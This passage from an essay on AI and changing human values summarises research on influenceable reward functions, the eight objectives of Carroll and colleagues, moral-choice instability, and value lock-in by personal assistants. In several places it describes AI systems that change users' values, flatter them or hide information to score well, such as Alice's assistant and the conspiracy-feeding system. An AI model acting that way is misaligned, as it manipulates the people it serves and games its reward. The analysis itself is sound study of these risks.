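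The builder of the repeating future is probably a realistic agent. It filled space with what it had valued from the start, and it would resist attempts to make it care about variety. None of this involves wireheading, so a critic can't dismiss the repeating future by saying its builder cheated by its own standards.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

People's values change too, and other agents can change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) begins with Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. An assistant that aims at her future satisfaction may soothe her worries about her health instead of improving her diet, because that is easier. She would then eat badly and feel content, in a way that would horrify her earlier self.

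To analyse such cases, they extend the Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions. The standard model contains a set of situations, a set of actions, the probability that an action will lead from one situation to another, and a reward function that scores each step. Their version adds a person's possible states of mind. Each state of mind has its own reward function, so the same step can score differently in different states of mind. An action can change the person's state of mind as well as his situation.

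A case is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have. In the main example, Bob's AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob scores doing nothing at 10 and being shown conspiracy theories at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores seeing more at 100 and doing nothing at −100. If the system stops showing them, he returns to his natural state. The best policy is never to show him conspiracy theories if judged by his natural values, and always to show them if judged by his later values.

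Suppose we score each step by the values Bob holds at that step and add up the results.

| Number of steps | System never influences Bob | System influences Bob at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

The first influence lowers the total by 100, but from the third step onwards the total is higher if Bob is made a conspiracy theorist. Scoring all ten steps by his natural values would give constant influence a total of −1,000 instead of 800.

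Bob's natural self could not settle the matter by objecting more strongly. If he knew the system would run for years, he could score the first influence at minus a million, but his later self could respond by raising his own scores, and the contest would never end. Carroll and colleagues conclude that adding up rewards this way depends on comparing the scores of different selves, which we have no agreed way to do.

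They also prove a theorem about a class of cases in which a person has two possible sets of values and can't return to the first after leaving it. Suppose that, in the long run, the average score per step is higher after the change than the best average available without it. If each step counts by the values held at that step, then every best policy over a long enough period will change the person. However costly the change is at the time, the later gains eventually outweigh it. (Bob's own case falls outside this class because he can recover, but the arithmetic is similar.)

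### Eight rules and their flaws

The table's totals use only one rule for deciding which of Bob's values count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules, which they call objectives, and find a flaw in each.

| Objective | Values that score each step | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Those the person starts with | May lock those values in or leave him miserable |
| Real-time reward | Those he holds at that step | Favours changing him if the gains last long enough |
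| Final reward | Those he ends up with | Favours changing him even when there is only one step |
| Natural shifts reward | Those he would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping him develop better values than these |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those he holds at that step, if they develop as they would have without the AI | May allow little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | Those he holds now, counting only the next step | Ignores later harm and can still favour influence |
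| Privileged reward | One set that someone has picked as correct | Someone has to pick it |
| ParetoUD | Every set he could come to have | May allow nothing except doing nothing |

Initial reward is the simplest form of the present standpoint, without any reflection. It protects Bob if he starts in his natural state. But if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the best policy is to keep him one, and if he recovered, the system would try to convert him back. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking him again later might not help, because he would repeat the preference the system had preserved.

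Acting on someone's original values can also change those values. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. His AI assistant can motivate him to pursue it. Once he becomes a poet, he hates the life and scores each further step at −10. By his original values, the assistant should still keep encouraging him. The inhabitants' standpoint gives the more humane answer, since hardly anyone thinks a man should stay miserable for an ambition he no longer has.

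Final reward corresponds to the inhabitants' standpoint, because only the values that exist at the end count. Real-time reward also counts people's objections during the change, but the theorem shows that these make no difference if the later satisfaction lasts long enough. Carroll and colleagues think both rules resemble current practice. Recommender systems often learn from clicks, which reflect what users want at the time. Chatbot developers often ask people to judge a response after reading it, so a chatbot can do well by flattering them or hiding information.

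Privileged reward could represent extrapolated values, and Carroll and colleagues give Coherent Extrapolated Volition as an example. It could also represent standpoint-independent value if the correct scores were ones that nobody actually gave. Nothing is wrong with this rule if the right set of values exists and we know what it is. But the rule doesn't help us find that set, and if we picked Derek's original ambition, it would still make him miserable.

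ParetoUD is stricter than requiring both present people and inhabitants to approve. A policy must rate at least as high as doing nothing by every set of values a person could come to have. Of the policies that pass, ParetoUD accepts only those for which no alternative rates higher by one set of values without rating lower by another. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes. Carroll and colleagues say that if a system can't do anything clearly good, this may be a reason to question whether anyone should build it.

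### The repeating future as a changing reward

We can describe a version of the repeating future in the same way. Suppose that at each step a population can have a new episode, which its members score at 7, or a replay, which they score at 0. They can also undergo an operation that permanently removes their love of novelty. They score the operation at −100, but afterwards they score every replay at 10.

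If we score each step by the values people hold at that step, having the operation gives a higher total score than refusing it from the 37th episode on. If people loathed the idea ten times as much, scoring it at −1,000, this would happen from the 337th. Stronger loathing only delays the result, as the theorem implies, because the edited population scores replays at 10 on average, compared with the unedited population's average of 7 for new episodes.

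Over 1,000 episodes, the operation and the replays score 9,890 under real-time reward, compared with 7,000 for staying as they are. The operation also scores higher under final reward. Under initial reward it scores −100, which is worse than staying as they are. The rules differ on the repeating future in the same way as they do on Bob.

What ParetoUD allows depends on what counts as doing nothing. If it means that people go on living varied lives, the operation is worse by their present values, so the rule forbids it. If a builder instead starts with an empty universe, there is nobody to edit. In the original worked example, both futures are better than doing nothing, whether judged by present values or by the inhabitants' values. Each future is better than the other by one of these two standards, so the rule allows both. If the builder could also make minds that hated all life, the rule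 would require their agreement too, and it would allow neither future.

### The same numbers in another story

Carroll and colleagues retell Bob's case with different characters but the same mathematics. Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or do nothing. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and doing nothing at 10. If the trainer nudges her, she becomes energetic and scores further nudges at 100 and doing nothing at −100.

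Many people who would leave Bob alone would nudge Diana, because they think her energetic self represents her better than her tired one. Yet every number in the two cases is the same, so any rule that uses only the numbers must give the same answer for both. Carroll and colleagues conclude that even if each case has a correct answer, we may not be able to find it from the formal structure alone.

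The same thing happens with the repeating future. A society that prizes honour might score a day with a fresh duel at 7 and a peaceful day at 0. Its members would be horrified to lose their love of duelling, and they score an operation that removes it at −100. After the operation, they score a peaceful day at 10 and a day with a duel at 7. These scores match those for novelty, but most readers would side with the edited population. If so, their objection to the repeating future can't simply be that earlier values should overrule later ones.

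Someone who judges every case by our current values can accept both verdicts, because we like novelty and dislike duels. But the original duellists could have used their own values to defend duelling, and the Victorians could have used theirs to defend piety.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the model may leave out facts that would distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. Perhaps Diana hired the trainer because she knew she would be tired, while nobody asked Bob. The model's reward functions also can't directly express a wish to have certain values, such as Diana's wish to be someone who enjoys exercise. Adding such facts would help explain why most people treat Bob and Diana differently, but we would still have to decide which facts mattered.

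The model also describes one person who changes. Bob's earlier and later selves share a life, so it makes sense to ask which self's values should represent him. A newly created inhabitant of the repeating future has no earlier self whose values could count as his initial ones. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending the model to the changing values of a whole society. That would suit a population whose values someone had edited, but a builder that replaces one population with another also changes who gives the scores.

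### Value lock-in

Judging a future by people's present values prevents a builder from gaining approval by changing those values, but it risks value lock-in, in which one set of values becomes so entrenched that later people can't revise it. It also assumes that we can say what people's present values are.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tested how stable people's moral choices are. In each session, participants made 60 choices about which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. Six of these choices appeared twice in every session. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks changed their answers to a repeated choice about 6 to 20 per cent of the time. They changed more often when each patient had several advantages over the other.

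Keswani and colleagues then trained AI models to predict the answers. Depending on the type of model, the error rate was 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. Some participants relied increasingly on the factor they cared about most. They may have been getting tired or may have worked out what they really thought, but we can't tell which from their choices alone.

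The study suggests that the values people hold now don't provide exact scores. In the worked example, the two futures are equally good if a repeat is worth about 70 per cent as much as the first play. Someone who held roughly that view might prefer one future this week and the other next week. The study lasted at most two weeks and used imaginary patients, so it doesn't suggest that people might soon stop caring about novelty.

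Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that developers should stop treating preferences as fixed targets and instead govern how AI systems change them. For example, people should be able to endorse the changes on reflection, and the changes should not come from manipulation. Alice's assistant does badly on these tests even though she ends up satisfied. Like other tests of how values changed, they give little guidance about newly made minds.

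Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model lock-in mathematically and simulate 1,000 people, each with a personal AI assistant. The values that work best in their society drift over time. People gradually adapt, but each assistant learns from its user's past values and pulls the user back towards them.

In a simplified version with one person and steady drift, the person's values settle at a constant distance behind the ones that work best:

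distance = speed of drift × (*p* + *m*) / (*m* × *u*)

Here *p* is the strength of the assistant's pull, *m* is how fast it updates its picture of the user, and *u* is how fast the user adapts to society. At the standard settings of *p* = 0.1, *m* = 0.1 and *u* = 0.05, the distance is 40 times the speed of drift, compared with 20 times if the assistant has no pull. Raising *p* to 0.4 increases the distance to 100 times the speed of drift, and raising *m* to 0.4 as well brings it back to 40 times.

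Sudden change causes a worse problem. In one simulation, a population with a weak pull of 0.1 recovered quickly from a large shock, while one with a pull of 0.5 stayed badly adapted. The second population kept using its assistants because they still agreed with its members.

The whole society can also slow down if its institutions follow people's values. If institutions adjust to people as fast as people adjust to institutions, society changes at half the speed that outside forces alone would produce when the assistants exert no pull, and at a third of that speed with a pull of 0.1 and the other standard settings. Tomašev and colleagues call this effect double stagnation. All these numbers come from a model, not observations of real people, so they show how lock-in could work but not how likely it is.

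In the model, some values also suit society best at each moment, and any distance from them counts as a loss. Tomašev and colleagues don't claim that those values are morally right, and they accept that people may sometimes have a duty to resist social change. They suggest that assistants should reduce their pull when users fall behind. To do so, an assistant would have to identify which values its user ought to be moving towards. If it took them from the surrounding society, and that society was drifting towards the repeating future, it would treat the user's remaining love of novelty as a failure to keep up.
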